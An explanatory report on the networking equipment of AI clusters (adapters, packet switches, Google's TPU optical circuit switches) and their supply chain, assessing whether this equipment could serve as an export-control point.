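# Network switches, adapters and optical circuit switches as a control point for AI computing

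## What do switches, adapters and optical circuit switches do in an AI cluster?

An AI cluster is a group of computers, usually in one building or on one campus, that work together on a single neural network. They do the arithmetic on accelerators, chips specialized for the matrix multiplications that make up most of a neural network's work. Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs are the best-known kinds. One accelerator would take far too long to train a leading model, so developers divide the job among tens of thousands or more, which exchange partial results throughout. The main devices in the network that carries this traffic are adapters, which connect machines to the network, and switches, which take in data on one cable and send it out on another. Some clusters, most notably Google's, also use optical circuit switches, which steer light from one fiber to another.

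Network switches, adapters and optical circuit switches have drawn less political attention than AI chips. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most capable AI chips to China, but those chips are of little use for training a large model if they cannot exchange data quickly. The network might therefore serve as a control point, meaning equipment that a government could withhold, limit or monitor to restrict what a buyer can do with AI chips. How promising this idea is depends a good deal on details of the equipment, such as how many switches a cluster needs and whether switches for AI differ from other switches.

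The usual way to restrict this equipment would be an export control. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps the Commerce Control List, which describes sensitive goods, software and technology, often by technical thresholds such as operations or bits per second. Each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). In 3A090, the entry for advanced AI chips, the 3 stands for electronics and the A for physical equipment and components. Each entry also lists one or more reasons for control, such as national security (NS), regional stability (RS) or anti-terrorism (AT), which determine which destinations need a licence. An exporter finds the product's ECCN and checks whether its reasons for control apply to the buyer's country. If they do, the exporter must either apply to BIS for a licence or fit the sale under a published exception.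 National security controls apply to China, but products controlled only for anti-terrorism need a licence for just a handful of countries, and most ordinary sales of them to China need none. Other rules apply to particular buyers and uses whatever the ECCN, and some cover goods that foreign factories make with American technology.

### One gradient exchange, step by step

*The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (van Berkel, 2026) divides a data center into servers, racks and pods. A server typically holds four to eight tightly coupled accelerators, and a rack is a cabinet of servers. A pod joins many racks and is the largest unit in which any accelerator can exchange data with any other at nearly uniform speed. Another network may connect the pods.

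Under data parallelism, a common way to divide the work of training, several groups of accelerators each hold a full copy of the model. In each training step, each copy processes a different batch of text and computes a gradient, a list with one number per parameter, which gives the direction and size of the change that would improve the model's predictions. The copies have to stay identical, so they all need the sum of the gradients before any of them changes its parameters. They get it through an operation called all-reduce, in which every accelerator contributes its own numbers and receives the total.

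Van Berkel reproduces a formula from the Belgian research institute IMEC for how long this takes. With N machines, K bytes of gradient and a network bandwidth of B bytes per second, the transfer time is 2K(N − 1)/(N × B). For large N this is close to 2K/B, because each machine sends roughly its whole gradient twice, once to add up the sums and once to distribute the totals. The transfer time therefore depends on each machine's bandwidth but hardly on the number of machines. A machine with 10 gigabytes of gradient and an 800-gigabit-per-second adapter (100 gigabytes per second) would need about a fifth of a second. Latency, or delay, adds a separate term that grows only with the logarithm of N. IMEC found this term negligible for training but not for inference (running a finished model).

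When accelerator A finishes its calculation, a slice of the gradient is in its memory and has to reach accelerator B at the other end of the hall. Software gives the adapter, also called a network interface card or NIC, the slice's location and destination. The adapter reads the data directly from A's memory, splits it into packets, and adds a header with B's address to each one. The server's main processor does none of the copying. Engineers call this technique remote direct memory access, or RDMA, because the adapter at the other end also writes the data directly into B's memory.

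A transceiver, a small module in the adapter's port, turns the electrical signal into light, and a fiber carries it to a leaf switch, which connects directly to a group of machines. There, a second transceiver turns the light back into electricity, and a switch chip looks up each packet's address in a table and sends the packet out through the right port. If B is connected to the same leaf, the packet goes straight down to it. Otherwise it goes up to a spine switch, which serves only to connect leaves to one another, then down to B's leaf and through B's adapter into B's memory. B adds the slice to its own numbers and passes the result along. Once the sum is complete, the total returns from B to A through the same kinds of device in reverse order.

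*Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo, Chow and colleagues, 2026) describes the networks on which OpenAI and Microsoft train their largest models. On one cluster with Nvidia adapters and switches, a two-byte message took 5.09 microseconds between machines on the same leaf switch and 6.54 microseconds when it had to cross a spine switch. Large transfers reached about 770 of the nominal 800 gigabits per second in both cases, so crossing the spine added 1.45 microseconds and had almost no effect on bandwidth.

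In an all-reduce, no accelerator can continue until the last slice of data has arrived, so one slow link delays them all, and a large cluster always has a broken link somewhere. Araujo and colleagues describe a training job on 50,000 GPUs in which one transceiver on a leaf switch glitched and took down four links, three of them to machines in the job. The whole job's throughput fell by about a quarter for the minute the glitch lasted, then recovered. Before they changed the design, a network failure of this kind could stop the job altogether.

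Multipath Reliable Connection (MRC), a new transport protocol, scatters the packets of a single transfer over many paths and, within a few tens of microseconds, stops using any path that loses packets. MRC runs in the adapters, which write a fixed route into each packet. The switches in these clusters follow that route, and OpenAI and Microsoft turned off the switches' own route-finding. *NVIDIA Spectrum-X* (Khashab, Gran Alcoz and colleagues, 2026) describes a different design, in which the adapter spreads traffic over several parallel networks and the switches choose the least loaded path inside each network for each packet, within hundreds of nanoseconds. The industry has not settled on how much of the routing to do in the adapter and how much in the switch.

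### Scale-up and scale-out

The path through leaf and spine is part of the scale-out network, which joins servers or racks into a cluster. Accelerators close to one another are also connected by a much faster scale-up network, which in Nvidia's products is NVLink. Nvidia's DGX GB200 reference architecture (2025), a published blueprint for clusters of its 72-GPU racks, puts 18 NVLink switch chips in each rack. Every GPU has one link to each chip, for a total of 1.8 terabytes per second per GPU. The same GPU connects beyond the rack through an adapter that carries 400 gigabits per second in each direction, or 0.1 terabytes per second counting both directions, so the ratio between the two connections is 18 to 1. On the H800 servers that the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model, the ratio was about 4 to 1, according to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025).

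Developers divide the work to fit the speeds of the scale-up and scale-out networks. Tensor parallelism splits single matrix multiplications among several accelerators and needs constant data exchange, so it normally stays inside the scale-up network. Pipeline parallelism assigns successive layers of the model to successive groups of machines, and data parallelism exchanges gradients once per step. Both can use the slower scale-out links. A bigger scale-up domain therefore reduces the load on the leaf and spine switches, but jobs too large for one rack still need them.

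The boundary between scale-up and scale-out depends on how engineers use the equipment as much as on the equipment itself. Broadcom sells its Tomahawk 6 switch chip for both. According to insideHPC's *Broadcom Ships Tomahawk 6 102.4 Tbps Switch* (2025), a single chip can connect 512 accelerators in a scale-up network, and a two-layer scale-out network built from the same chip can connect more than 100,000. NVLink switches, by contrast, use only Nvidia's own protocol and come as part of the rack.

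### InfiniBand and Ethernet

Scale-out networks use either InfiniBand or Ethernet. InfiniBand became established in scientific supercomputing, is built around RDMA, and is now mostly an Nvidia product line called Quantum. Ethernet is the standard network technology in offices and data centers, and many companies make Ethernet equipment. RDMA was added to it later through an extension called RoCE (RDMA over Converged Ethernet).

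InfiniBand has long been faster than RoCE. Zhao and colleagues measured 2.8 microseconds for a 64-byte message between machines on one leaf and 3.7 across leaves, against 3.6 and 5.6 for RoCE. They also note that InfiniBand hardware costs significantly more and that its switches typically had 64 ports, compared with 128 for RoCE, which makes large clusters harder to build. AI clusters have since shifted toward Ethernet. *The Multipath Reliable Connection (MRC) Transport* (2026), the technical description of the OpenAI and Microsoft protocol, calls RoCE the dominant open standard in production AI clusters. The clusters that Araujo and colleagues describe all run on Ethernet, with adapters from Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom and switch chips from Nvidia and Broadcom. Nvidia sells both InfiniBand and Ethernet equipment. Khashab and colleagues report that by May 2026 its Ethernet system connected more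 than a million GPUs at tens of customers.

This shift makes network equipment harder to control, because Ethernet switches also carry the other traffic in a data center. In its blueprint for clusters of another system, the eight-GPU DGX B300, Nvidia (2025) uses the SN5600D switch both to carry gradients and to run the management network, and offers it for storage. In a design for Nvidia's GB300 racks, Cisco uses one switch model in both the leaf and spine positions. Peter Del Vecchio, who manages Broadcom's Tomahawk line of switch chips, told the trade publication Gazettabyte that the company had intended Tomahawk 5 mainly for general data center networks. The chip was already on sale when ChatGPT appeared. Port speed and total capacity show how fast a switch is, but not whether it will carry gradients or video.

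### Packets and circuits

The switches described so far are all packet switches. A packet switch routes each packet separately, so thousands of data flows can share one cable, and the pattern of traffic can change from one microsecond to the next. This requires a large chip that uses a lot of power, plus transceivers on every port to convert light into electricity and back.

A circuit switch works more like an old telephone exchange. An operator or a program connects two ports, and whatever enters one comes out of the other until the connection is changed. An optical circuit switch (OCS) does this with light, for instance by tilting tiny mirrors. Because it never reads the data, it needs no switch chip like the Tomahawk, and it works regardless of the data rate. *Opus* (2026), which proposes replacing part of the packet network in GPU clusters with OCSs, models the cost of upgrading a cluster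 to transceivers twice as fast while keeping the same optical switches. The upgraded network performs within 0.2 percent of an 800-gigabit packet network, at about half the network cost and an eighth of the power.

An OCS cannot replace packet switches everywhere. Each of its ports connects to only one other port at a time, so it suits traffic that stays between the same partners for a long time, as much training traffic does. When every accelerator needs to reach many others in quick succession, either the switch has to reconfigure or the data has to hop through intermediate machines. *Opus* finds that the overhead of those extra hops begins to be noticeable as such traffic grows. Google has used optical circuit switches in its TPU pods since TPU v4, in a network whose shape suits them.

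### How many devices a cluster needs

The standard layout for packet switches is the fat tree, in which every machine can send at full speed to any other at the same time. Its size depends on the radix, k, which is the number of ports on a switch at a given speed. In a two-layer tree, each leaf switch uses half its ports, k/2, for machines and the other half for spine switches. Each spine uses its k ports for leaves, one port per leaf, so the tree can have k leaves, k/2 spines and k²/2 machines. *Reliability and Survivability Analysis of Data Center Network Topologies* (2015) derives that a three-layer tree has k pods, each with k/2 leaf switches that serve k/2 machines apiece, for k³/4 machines in all.

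A full fat tree with L layers joins 2(k/2)^L endpoints and uses (2L − 1)(k/2)^(L−1) switches. An endpoint here is one adapter port, and most AI clusters have one per accelerator. The tree therefore has k/(2L − 1) endpoints per switch, which is a third of the radix with two layers and a fifth with three.

One example is Broadcom's Tomahawk 6, which began shipping in June 2025. Converge Digest reports that it went from samples to production deployment in under nine months. It switches 102.4 terabits per second, which a manufacturer can divide into 128 ports of 800 gigabits per second. With k = 128, two layers connect 2 × 64² = 8,192 endpoints using 3 × 64 = 192 switches (128 leaves and 64 spines). Three layers connect 2 × 64³ = 524,288 endpoints using 5 × 64² = 20,480 switches. The table compares this with the previous generation of chip, which has half the capacity. In every row, each endpoint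 gets 800 gigabits per second.

| Switch chip and division into ports | Layers | Endpoints | Switches | Endpoints per switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51.2 Tb/s, 64 × 800 Gb/s | 2 | 2,048 | 96 | 21 |
| 51.2 Tb/s, 64 × 800 Gb/s | 3 | 65,536 | 5,120 | 13 |
| 102.4 Tb/s, 128 × 800 Gb/s | 2 | 8,192 | 192 | 43 |
| 102.4 Tb/s, 128 × 800 Gb/s | 3 | 524,288 | 20,480 | 26 |
| 102.4 Tb/s, 512 × 200 Gb/s, four parallel networks | 2 | 131,072 | 3,072 | 43 |

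Doubling the capacity of the switch chip lets a two-layer tree connect four times as many endpoints and a three-layer tree eight times as many. A builder with the weaker chip can still make a network of the same size but may need another layer, which is expensive. *Extreme-Scale Interconnection Networks* (2026) calculates that going from three layers to four with 64-port switches takes 40 percent more switches and 50 percent more cable, which it considers prohibitive. Zhao and colleagues put the network cost per endpoint at about $4,390 with two layers and $7,500 with three.

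The arithmetic also explains Broadcom's (2022) claim that one Tomahawk 5 chip, launched that year, replaced 48 of the first-generation chips from 2014. After four doublings, the new chip has only 16 times the capacity of the old one. But connecting small switches to act as one big switch takes a two-layer tree, which needs three times as many chips as the port count alone would require. Matching one Tomahawk 5 therefore takes 16 × 3 = 48 of the old chips.

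The last row of the table shows how builders of the largest clusters now avoid the third layer. They divide each adapter's bandwidth into several slower ports and connect each port to a separate network, called a plane. Dividing each switch chip's capacity the same way gives it more ports. Araujo and colleagues consider how to connect 100,000 GPUs at 800 gigabits each using 51.2-terabit switches. With full-speed ports, a three-layer network can connect only about 65,000 GPUs. With eight 100-gigabit planes, each switch has 512 ports, and two layers can connect 131,072 GPUs. This design needs three fifths of the switches and two thirds of the optics of a three-layer network with the same bandwidth.

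Manufacturers' headline figures rely on splitting the network into planes. Broadcom advertises that Tomahawk 6 can connect 128,000 accelerators in two layers, but Gazettabyte points out that this assumes only 200 gigabits per second per endpoint. Reaching 800 takes four planes and four times as many switches. With multiple planes, the adapter also has to spread its traffic evenly across them and handle packets that arrive out of order. *Multi-Plane HyperX* (Wang, Lei and Dong, 2026) notes that such an adapter needs some of the functions of a switch.

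Nvidia's published DGX B300 design matches the formula exactly. At its maximum size of 8,192 GPUs, it uses 256 leaf and 128 spine switches. Each 51.2-terabit switch has 128 ports when each port runs at 400 gigabits per second, and every GPU connects to two planes at that speed. The formula with k = 128 gives 128 leaves and 64 spines per plane, or 256 and 128 for two planes. According to Nvidia's *Network Fabrics* page, one reason for using two planes is that a cluster of this size would otherwise need a third layer of switches. The 102.4-terabit chip would do the same job in one plane with half as many switches.

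The InfiniBand design for the GB200 racks fits the formula less closely. For 9,216 GPUs, Nvidia lists 512 leaf, 384 spine and 144 core switches (the core is the third layer), or 1,040 in all, while the formula for three layers of 64-port switches gives 720. The difference arises because Nvidia, for convenience, gives each rack its own four leaf switches, one for each of the four GPUs on a tray. With 18 trays in a rack, each leaf switch uses 18 ports for GPUs and another 18 for links upward, leaving 28 of its 64 ports empty. The formula therefore gives a minimum, and a builder who gives each rack its own leaf switches may buy nearly half as many switches again.

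The same cluster contains 9,216 adapters for the scale-out network, one per GPU, and another 4,608 for storage and management. Its 128 racks also contain 2,304 NVLink switch chips. The cluster has only one scale-out switch for every nine GPUs, and the B300 design has one for every 21.

A much higher ratio of switches to GPUs circulates among investors. In an August 2026 research note carried by the financial site 金融界 (2026), the brokerage China Galaxy Securities put it at one switch for every three or four GPUs in AI clusters. It attributed this to AI networks providing as much bandwidth upward from each switch as downward. That cannot be the whole explanation, since the fat-tree formula already assumes equal bandwidth and still yields 26 to 43 endpoints per switch for a 128-port chip. The figure makes sense if it includes scale-up switches. A GB200 rack has 18 NVLink chips for 72 GPUs, or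 one for every four, before counting any leaf switches. With the scale-out switches included, the 9,216-GPU cluster has one switch or switch chip for every 2.8 GPUs. The brokerage does not explain its method, so this is a reconstruction, but it means that estimates of how many switches a country would need can differ tenfold depending on what the estimator counts.

### The network's share of the cost

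A common rule is that the network accounts for 10 percent of a data center's cost. *I've Got 99 Problems But FLOPS Ain't One* (2024) applies this rule to a hypothetical site, which gives a network budget of $5 billion. It finds that an ordinary fat tree there would need four layers, 87,500 switches and 2.4 million links between them, and would cost far more than the budget. The rule is therefore partly a target that designers meet by leaving out layers. Van Berkel's cost breakdown gives a lower figure of 3 to 5 percent, or $1 billion to $2 billion for a one-gigawatt site, but its percentages add up to more than 100 even at their low ends, so it deserves less weight.

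A rough check supports a network share of about a tenth of the capital cost. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that a data center typically costs $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. At 120 kilowatts for a rack of 72 GPUs, a gigawatt supports about 600,000 GPUs, so each GPU and its share of the building cost about $73,000. Wang and colleagues calculate the cost of a network for 65,536 endpoints, assuming prices of $40,000 for a 102.4-terabit switch and $100 to $1,200 for a transceiver, depending on speed. The network costs $5,075 per endpoint with two layers and eight planes, and $10,323 with three layers, or 7 to 14 percent of the capital cost per GPU. This share is raised by the network's bandwidth of 1.6 terabits per second per endpoint, four times that of the GB200 racks. However, the calculation leaves out the adapters and the NVLink switches, which would add to the network's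 cost.

Most of that money goes on transceivers. In the three-layer version, transceivers account for about $7,200 of the $10,323 and switches for about $3,100. In the cheaper version, transceivers account for $3,200 and switches for $1,875. On these assumptions, the packet switches in the scale-out network account for roughly 3 to 4 percent of the cluster's cost.

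## How do the optical circuit switches in Google's TPU pods work?

The chips in a TPU pod connect directly to their neighbors, without leaf or spine switches. Every TPU since 2017 has had a router on the chip for these links, and data for a distant chip hops from router to router. Google calls the links the inter-chip interconnect, or ICI, and they are the TPU's scale-up network. In training pods they form a torus, a grid whose opposite edges connect so that every row closes into a ring. This shape suits all-reduce because partial sums can travel around the rings from neighbor to neighbor.

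Copper cables join 64 chips into a 4 × 4 × 4 block, which Google also calls a cube, and the optical circuit switches join the blocks to one another over the grid's longer links. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) describes the switches as essentially a physical layer below the ICI. They determine which fibers are connected, and the routers in the chips direct data over those connections.

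### Inside the switch

Google's own switch, Palomar, has 136 fiber ports on each of two sides and can connect any port on one side to any port on the other. *Mission Apollo* (Urata, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes it most fully. Light enters through a two-dimensional array of fibers, and a lens in front of each fiber shapes the light into a narrow beam. The beam crosses the open space inside the box, bouncing off two tiny mirrors in turn, and enters the lens of the outgoing fiber.

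The mirrors are micro-electromechanical systems (MEMS), moving parts etched into silicon much as chips are. Each mirror is coated with gold and tilts about two axes when the control board applies a high voltage. Two mirrors per path give the four degrees of freedom needed to hit the outgoing fiber in the right place and at the right angle. Each piece of silicon has 176 mirrors, and Google uses the best 136.

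A slightly misaligned mirror loses light, so the switch monitors the alignment with a separate infrared beam on each mirror array. This beam has a wavelength of 850 nanometers, while the data signals use about 1,300 nanometers. A camera records the reflections, and software adjusts the voltages that position the mirrors to minimize the loss. Older designs could need a sensor for every mirror, so using one camera per array made the switch much easier to manufacture.

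Circulators sit outside the switch, at the ends of the fibers. An ordinary optical link uses one fiber in each direction, but circulators let both directions share a single fiber, which halves the number of fibers and switch ports. Each circulator has three ports. Light from the transmitter enters the first and leaves by the second, into the fiber, while light arriving from the fiber enters the second and leaves by the third, into the receiver. Because both directions share the fiber, any stray reflection mixes with the incoming signal, and Google had to develop its own transceivers to cope with this. *Lightwave Fabrics* (Liu, Urata and colleagues, 2023) reports that a TPU v4 pod with standard transceivers would need 96 switches instead of 48.

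The mirrors take milliseconds to turn. An 800-gigabit-per-second link could carry a gigabyte in ten milliseconds, so a switch like this is too slow to change paths for every packet. TPU v4 doesn't need it to, because it keeps one arrangement for the whole of a training job.

The mirrors reflect light the same way at any data rate, so Google has kept the same switch design through four generations of transceivers, from 40 to 400 gigabits per second. The lenses and coatings limit the switch to a certain range of wavelengths. A connection can lose up to about 2 decibels, or a little over a third of the light, and the transceivers must make up for this loss. The switch draws at most 108 watts.

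### From the data center network to the pod

Google first used optical circuit switches in Jupiter, its general data center network. Jupiter had been a tree of packet switches in which a spine layer connected large groups of switches called aggregation blocks. Google removed the spine and connected the blocks to each other through optical switches. Poutievski, Mashayekhi and colleagues report in *Jupiter Evolving* (2022) that during a decade of such changes the network became five times as fast, with 30 percent lower capital cost and 41 percent lower power. Liu and colleagues attribute the savings to removing the spine and its transceivers. For the first several years Google bought the optical switches from an outside vendor, but it had trouble maintaining their reliability and quality at scale, so it designed its own switch, Palomar. By 2022 it had built tens of thousands of them.

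Google then brought the switches to its TPU pods because of a cabling problem. In the TPU v3 pod, some of the links that close the rings were too long for copper and had to be optical, and an optical link costs more than ten times as much as an electrical one. A pod four times the size would need even more optical links and contain more servers that could fail. Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues (2023), in *TPU v4*, explain that Google moved to a three-dimensional torus and put switches on the optical links, so that the links could be reconnected to bypass broken units. They believe TPU v4 was the first commercial supercomputer built this way.

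### Blocks, ports and pods

A TPU v4 pod has 48 optical circuit switches because of how its blocks are wired. Each 4 × 4 × 4 block of chips has six faces with 16 optical links each, or 96 links. Closing a ring requires connecting a link on one face to its counterpart on the opposite face, and a switch can only connect fibers that are plugged into it. Both links in a pair therefore go to the same switch, and a block's 48 pairs need 48 switches. Every switch takes one pair of links from every block, so its 128 working ports (another eight are spares for tests and repairs) can serve 64 blocks of 64 chips each, or 4,096 chips.

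| Pod | Announced | Chips | Building blocks | Optical circuit switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v2 | 2017 | 256 | none | no |
| TPU v3 | 2018 | 1,024 | none | no |
| TPU v4 | 2021 | 4,096 | 64 of 64 chips | 48 |
| TPU v5p | 2023 | 8,960 | 140 of 64 chips | yes |
| Ironwood | 2025 | 9,216 | 144 of 64 chips | yes |
| TPU 8t | 2026 | 9,600 | 150 of 64 chips | yes |
| TPU 8i | 2026 | 1,152 | 36 of 32 chips | yes |

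*Throughput-Optimized Networks at Scale* (2026) confirms that Google has kept the 64-chip block from TPU v4 through TPU 8t, its current training chip. But the switches must now have more ports. With the same wiring, Ironwood's 144 blocks would need 288 ports on each switch, and TPU 8t's 150 blocks would need 300. Liu and colleagues mentioned in 2023 that Google was developing a 300 × 300 switch, so the newer pods probably still have 48 switches each, though this is an inference from the arithmetic.

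The Ironwood pod has an odd size, 144 blocks, because of the switches. A popular job size is 2,048 chips, or 32 blocks. Four such jobs use 128 blocks, leaving 16 to replace any that fail.

TPU 8i, which Google designed mainly for inference, replaces the torus with a network called Boardfly. A torus is slow when a model has to send data between arbitrary pairs of chips, because a packet may need 16 hops to cross a 1,024-chip torus. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) describes how Boardfly uses copper to connect 32 chips into a group and optical circuit switches to connect every group directly to every other. The longest route is seven hops. Each group has 40 optical ports and uses 35 of them to reach the other 35 groups, according to *Shiftfly* (2026). Up to 1,024 of the 1,152 chips are active at a time, which leaves the equivalent of four groups spare.

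Jouppi and colleagues report that optical equipment accounts for less than 5 percent of a TPU v4 pod's capital cost and less than 3 percent of its power. Those figures include the switches, transceivers and fiber, but exclude the copper links, the routers inside the chips and any network outside the pod. Jobs too large for one pod still depend on packet switches. Google's new Virgo network uses two layers of them to connect more than 134,000 TPU 8t chips.

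### Assembling a slice

Each job uses part of a pod, which Google calls a slice. Suppose a user asks for a slice of 192 chips in the shape 4 × 4 × 12, which is three blocks end to end. *Resiliency at Scale* (Zu, Ghaffarkhah and colleagues, 2024) describes the software that carries out such a request. Borg, Google's cluster scheduler, picks three idle, healthy blocks, which can be anywhere in the pod. A second program, the Pod Manager, then sends the switches instructions for turning their mirrors.

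Sixteen of the 48 switches handle the long dimension. Each connects the far face of A to the near face of B, the far face of B to the near face of C, and the far face of C back to the near face of A, which makes a ring of 12 chips. The other 32 switches handle the two short dimensions. They connect each block to itself, which makes rings of four chips. Each switch makes three connections for this slice, for a total of 144. The software then tests the machines, loads routing tables into the chips and starts the job.

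Suppose a server in block B fails. Monitoring software alerts the job, which saves its state if it still can and stops. Borg removes B from the pool. If it keeps A and C, it adds one more block, D. The 16 switches for the long dimension connect A to D and D to C, and the other 32 close D's short rings. This makes 64 new connections and leaves the other 80 unchanged. The job then resumes from its last saved state, without a technician moving any cables or jobs in other blocks being interrupted.

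The switches can fail too. If each works 99.9 percent of the time, all 48 are working at once only about 95 percent of the time. One failed switch removes one of the 48 link positions from every slice of more than one block, but TPU v4 can route packets around the missing links. Zu and colleagues report that, with this rerouting, the whole system is available 99.98 percent of the time.

### What a pod loses with fixed cables

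If a technician ran fibers directly from A to B, B to C and C to A, the same chips could run the same job at the same speed. Google's earlier pods had fixed connections like these. TPU v2 was a 16 × 16 torus and TPU v3 a 32 × 32 torus. Google also joined four v3 pods into a single 4,096-chip mesh, although with limited routing. Conventional supercomputers have used three-dimensional tori too.

Fixed cabling is slightly cheaper as well. Liu and colleagues compare the TPU v4 pod with a version in which short-range optical cables permanently connect the 64 blocks. The switched pod costs 6 percent more and uses 1 percent more power. (Their wording is ambiguous, but the figures make sense only as comparisons of whole pods.)

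The extra money mainly buys protection against failure. Liu and colleagues calculate how much of a pod Google could promise to users who want 1,024-chip slices, if each server works 99.9 percent of the time and the promise must hold 97 percent of the time. Google could promise 75 percent of the pod with the switches and 25 percent without them.

Simple probability reproduces both numbers. Each server hosts four chips, so a 1,024-chip slice needs 256 servers, and all of them work at once with probability 0.999^256, or 77 percent. A fixed pod has four such slices. At least one is intact 99.7 percent of the time, but at least two are intact only 96.2 percent of the time, just short of the 97 percent target, so Google could promise only one. In a switched pod, any 16 healthy blocks can form a slice. About one block in 64 is down at a given moment, which rules out a fourth slice but leaves more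 than enough blocks for three. The size of the gap depends on the target. With a target of 96 percent, the fixed pod's share would double to 50 percent.

More reliable servers would also narrow the gap. A fixed slice of 3,072 chips needs 768 servers working at once. That would happen 46 percent of the time if each server were available 99.9 percent of the time, and 93 percent of the time if each were available 99.99 percent of the time. This is roughly why Google could manage without optical switches at 1,024 chips but wanted them at 4,096.

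Without the switches, a pod would also lose the choice of shape. Liu and colleagues measured training speed on full 4,096-chip pods against a fixed 16 × 16 × 16 arrangement. A 70-billion-parameter model ran 3.3 times as fast in the shape 4 × 4 × 256, a 35-billion-parameter model ran 1.5 times as fast in 8 × 16 × 32, and a 150-billion-parameter model was already in its best shape. The factor of 3.3 overstates the loss for a buyer who knows in advance which model to train, since that buyer could lay fixed cables in the best shape for it, but it is a fair measure for a company like Google, whose pods run many different jobs.

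The switches also make pods easier to deploy and schedule. A TPU v3 pod was unusable until all 1,024 chips and every cable were in place, whereas each v4 block can start work as soon as its rack is ready. A 256-chip job on v3 had to wait for 256 adjacent idle chips, which v4 does not require. On one day in November 2022, 29 percent of TPU v4 slices were smaller than a single block, so they hardly needed the switches.

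An owner without optical switches could use packet switches instead of fixed cables. Jouppi and colleagues estimate that 568 InfiniBand switches would replace the 48 optical ones in a TPU v4 pod, with InfiniBand links half as fast as the ICI. In their simulations, all-reduce operations took 1.8 to 2.4 times as long over InfiniBand. Because communication is only part of training, they estimate that training overall might slow by as little as 10 percent. Liu and colleagues find that a pod built on Google's own packet network would cost 24 percent more than one with fixed cables.

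Withholding optical circuit switches from a buyer would therefore be a weak restriction. A pod without them would be less reliable, less flexible or more expensive, but it would still work, and each 64-chip block would run at full speed on its copper links alone. The restriction would hurt a cloud company with a changing mix of jobs more than a government that wanted to run one large job for months and had technicians to move cables.

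Whoever controls the Pod Manager decides which blocks form one machine, and ICI traffic can pass between two blocks only if a chain of mirrors connects them. Jouppi and colleagues call this an air gap between slices and present it as a security benefit for customers who share a pod. The same property could help an inspector verify how large a job is. However, the ordinary data center network also connects the blocks' servers, though it is 50 to 100 times slower than the ICI. And because the switch only redirects light, anyone with access to the hall could bypass it with a length of fiber.

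### Other users and other designs

Manufacturers now offer optical circuit switches for GPU clusters. Marvell's *How Optical Circuit Switching (OCS) Enables Large-scale GPU Clusters* presents the R300, a switch from the American company Lumentum, as a way to replace or bypass spine switches. That is closer to what Google did in Jupiter than to a TPU pod. GPUs lack the TPU's long-distance router, so a GPU cluster keeps its leaf switches. A builder who could not get the optical switch would buy ordinary spine switches. Marvell's description shows that the R300 is on the market but not how many clusters use it. Researchers have gone further in demonstrations. In one, called TopoOpt, they used a robotic patch panel, according to Lightwave's *Use of large-scale optical circuit switches to improve machine learning*.

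Tilting mirrors are one of several ways to redirect light. The table gives a 2023 comparison by Liu and colleagues, so the port counts may be out of date.

| Technology | Ports | Switching time | Light lost | Relative cost | Holds its setting without power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMS mirrors | 320 × 320 | milliseconds | under 3 dB | medium | no |
| Robotic patch panel | 1,008 × 1,008 | minutes per connection | under 1 dB | medium | yes |
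| Piezoelectric | 576 × 576 | milliseconds | under 2.5 dB | high | no |
| Guided wave | 16 × 16 | nanoseconds | under 6 dB | low | no |

A piezoelectric switch points the fibers at one another using materials that change shape under a voltage. It loses little light but is complicated to assemble. In a guided-wave switch, the light stays in channels on a chip, which makes the device small, cheap and very fast but has limited it to a few ports. Silicon photonics, which makes optical circuits with the chip industry's methods, can combine such channels with microscopic moving parts. Liu and colleagues expect that combination to switch faster than Palomar and at lower voltages. Vijaya Kumar, Devraj and colleagues (2024) have built a prototype that uses photonics to connect the chips inside one server.

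Liquid-crystal switches, which the comparison leaves out, have no moving parts. A voltage across the crystal changes the polarization of the light, and an optical element then sends the beam in one of two directions depending on its polarization. Many such stages in a row can select among many ports.

Even the slowest of these technologies might be adequate for a large training job. Each TPU v4 switch carries at most 64 links between blocks, so if a robot took a few minutes to move each link, 48 robotic panels working in parallel could rearrange a whole pod in several hours. That would be too slow for the small jobs Google runs every day, but it would be a minor delay before a training run of several months.

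## Who makes these devices, and how concentrated is the supply?

American companies design most of the world's fastest switch chips and adapters, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the chips, and Chinese companies make most of the transceivers. The United States could therefore restrict sales of switches and adapters by regulating only a few firms. But it depends on China for transceivers, which cost more than the switches they connect. In 2026, US officials began drafting a ban on importing new Chinese transceiver models.

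### Switches and the chips inside them

The company that sells a switch often did not design the chip inside it. Broadcom and Marvell sell switch chips to other companies, while Nvidia and Cisco design chips mainly for their own switches. Arista, an American company that sells mostly to data centers, builds its switches around Broadcom's chips. The largest cloud companies also order switches directly from contract manufacturers, such as Celestica of Toronto and Accton and Quanta of Taiwan, which buy the chips and assemble the switches.

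The market research firm IDC reports in *NVIDIA Becomes #1 in Datacenter Ethernet Switching* (2026) that companies sold $15.4 billion of Ethernet switches in the first quarter of 2026. Data centers accounted for $10.0 billion of that, 61 percent more than a year earlier. IDC gives data center market shares for Nvidia and Arista, and its other figures can be used to estimate shares for the next three vendors.

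| Vendor | Ethernet switch revenue, first quarter of 2026 | Share of data center revenue | Switch chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $2.1 billion | 21.5% | its own |
| Arista | $2.2 billion | 20.7% | mostly Broadcom's |
| Cisco | $4.5 billion | about 18% | mostly its own |
| HPE, including Juniper | $985 million | about 3% | mixed |
| Huawei | $895 million | at most 9% | mostly its own |

Between 28 and 37 percent of data center revenue went to companies not listed in this table, many of them contract manufacturers. The five vendors hold 69.7 percent of the whole Ethernet switch market, according to the China Galaxy Securities note carried by 金融界.

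IDC describes this as the first quarter in which Nvidia was the largest data center vendor, but IDC (2025) had already ranked Nvidia first in the second quarter of 2025, with a 25.9 percent share. IDC may have revised the older figures. A few very large orders can also move these shares by several percentage points between quarters, so the exact ranking matters less than the small number of companies near the top.

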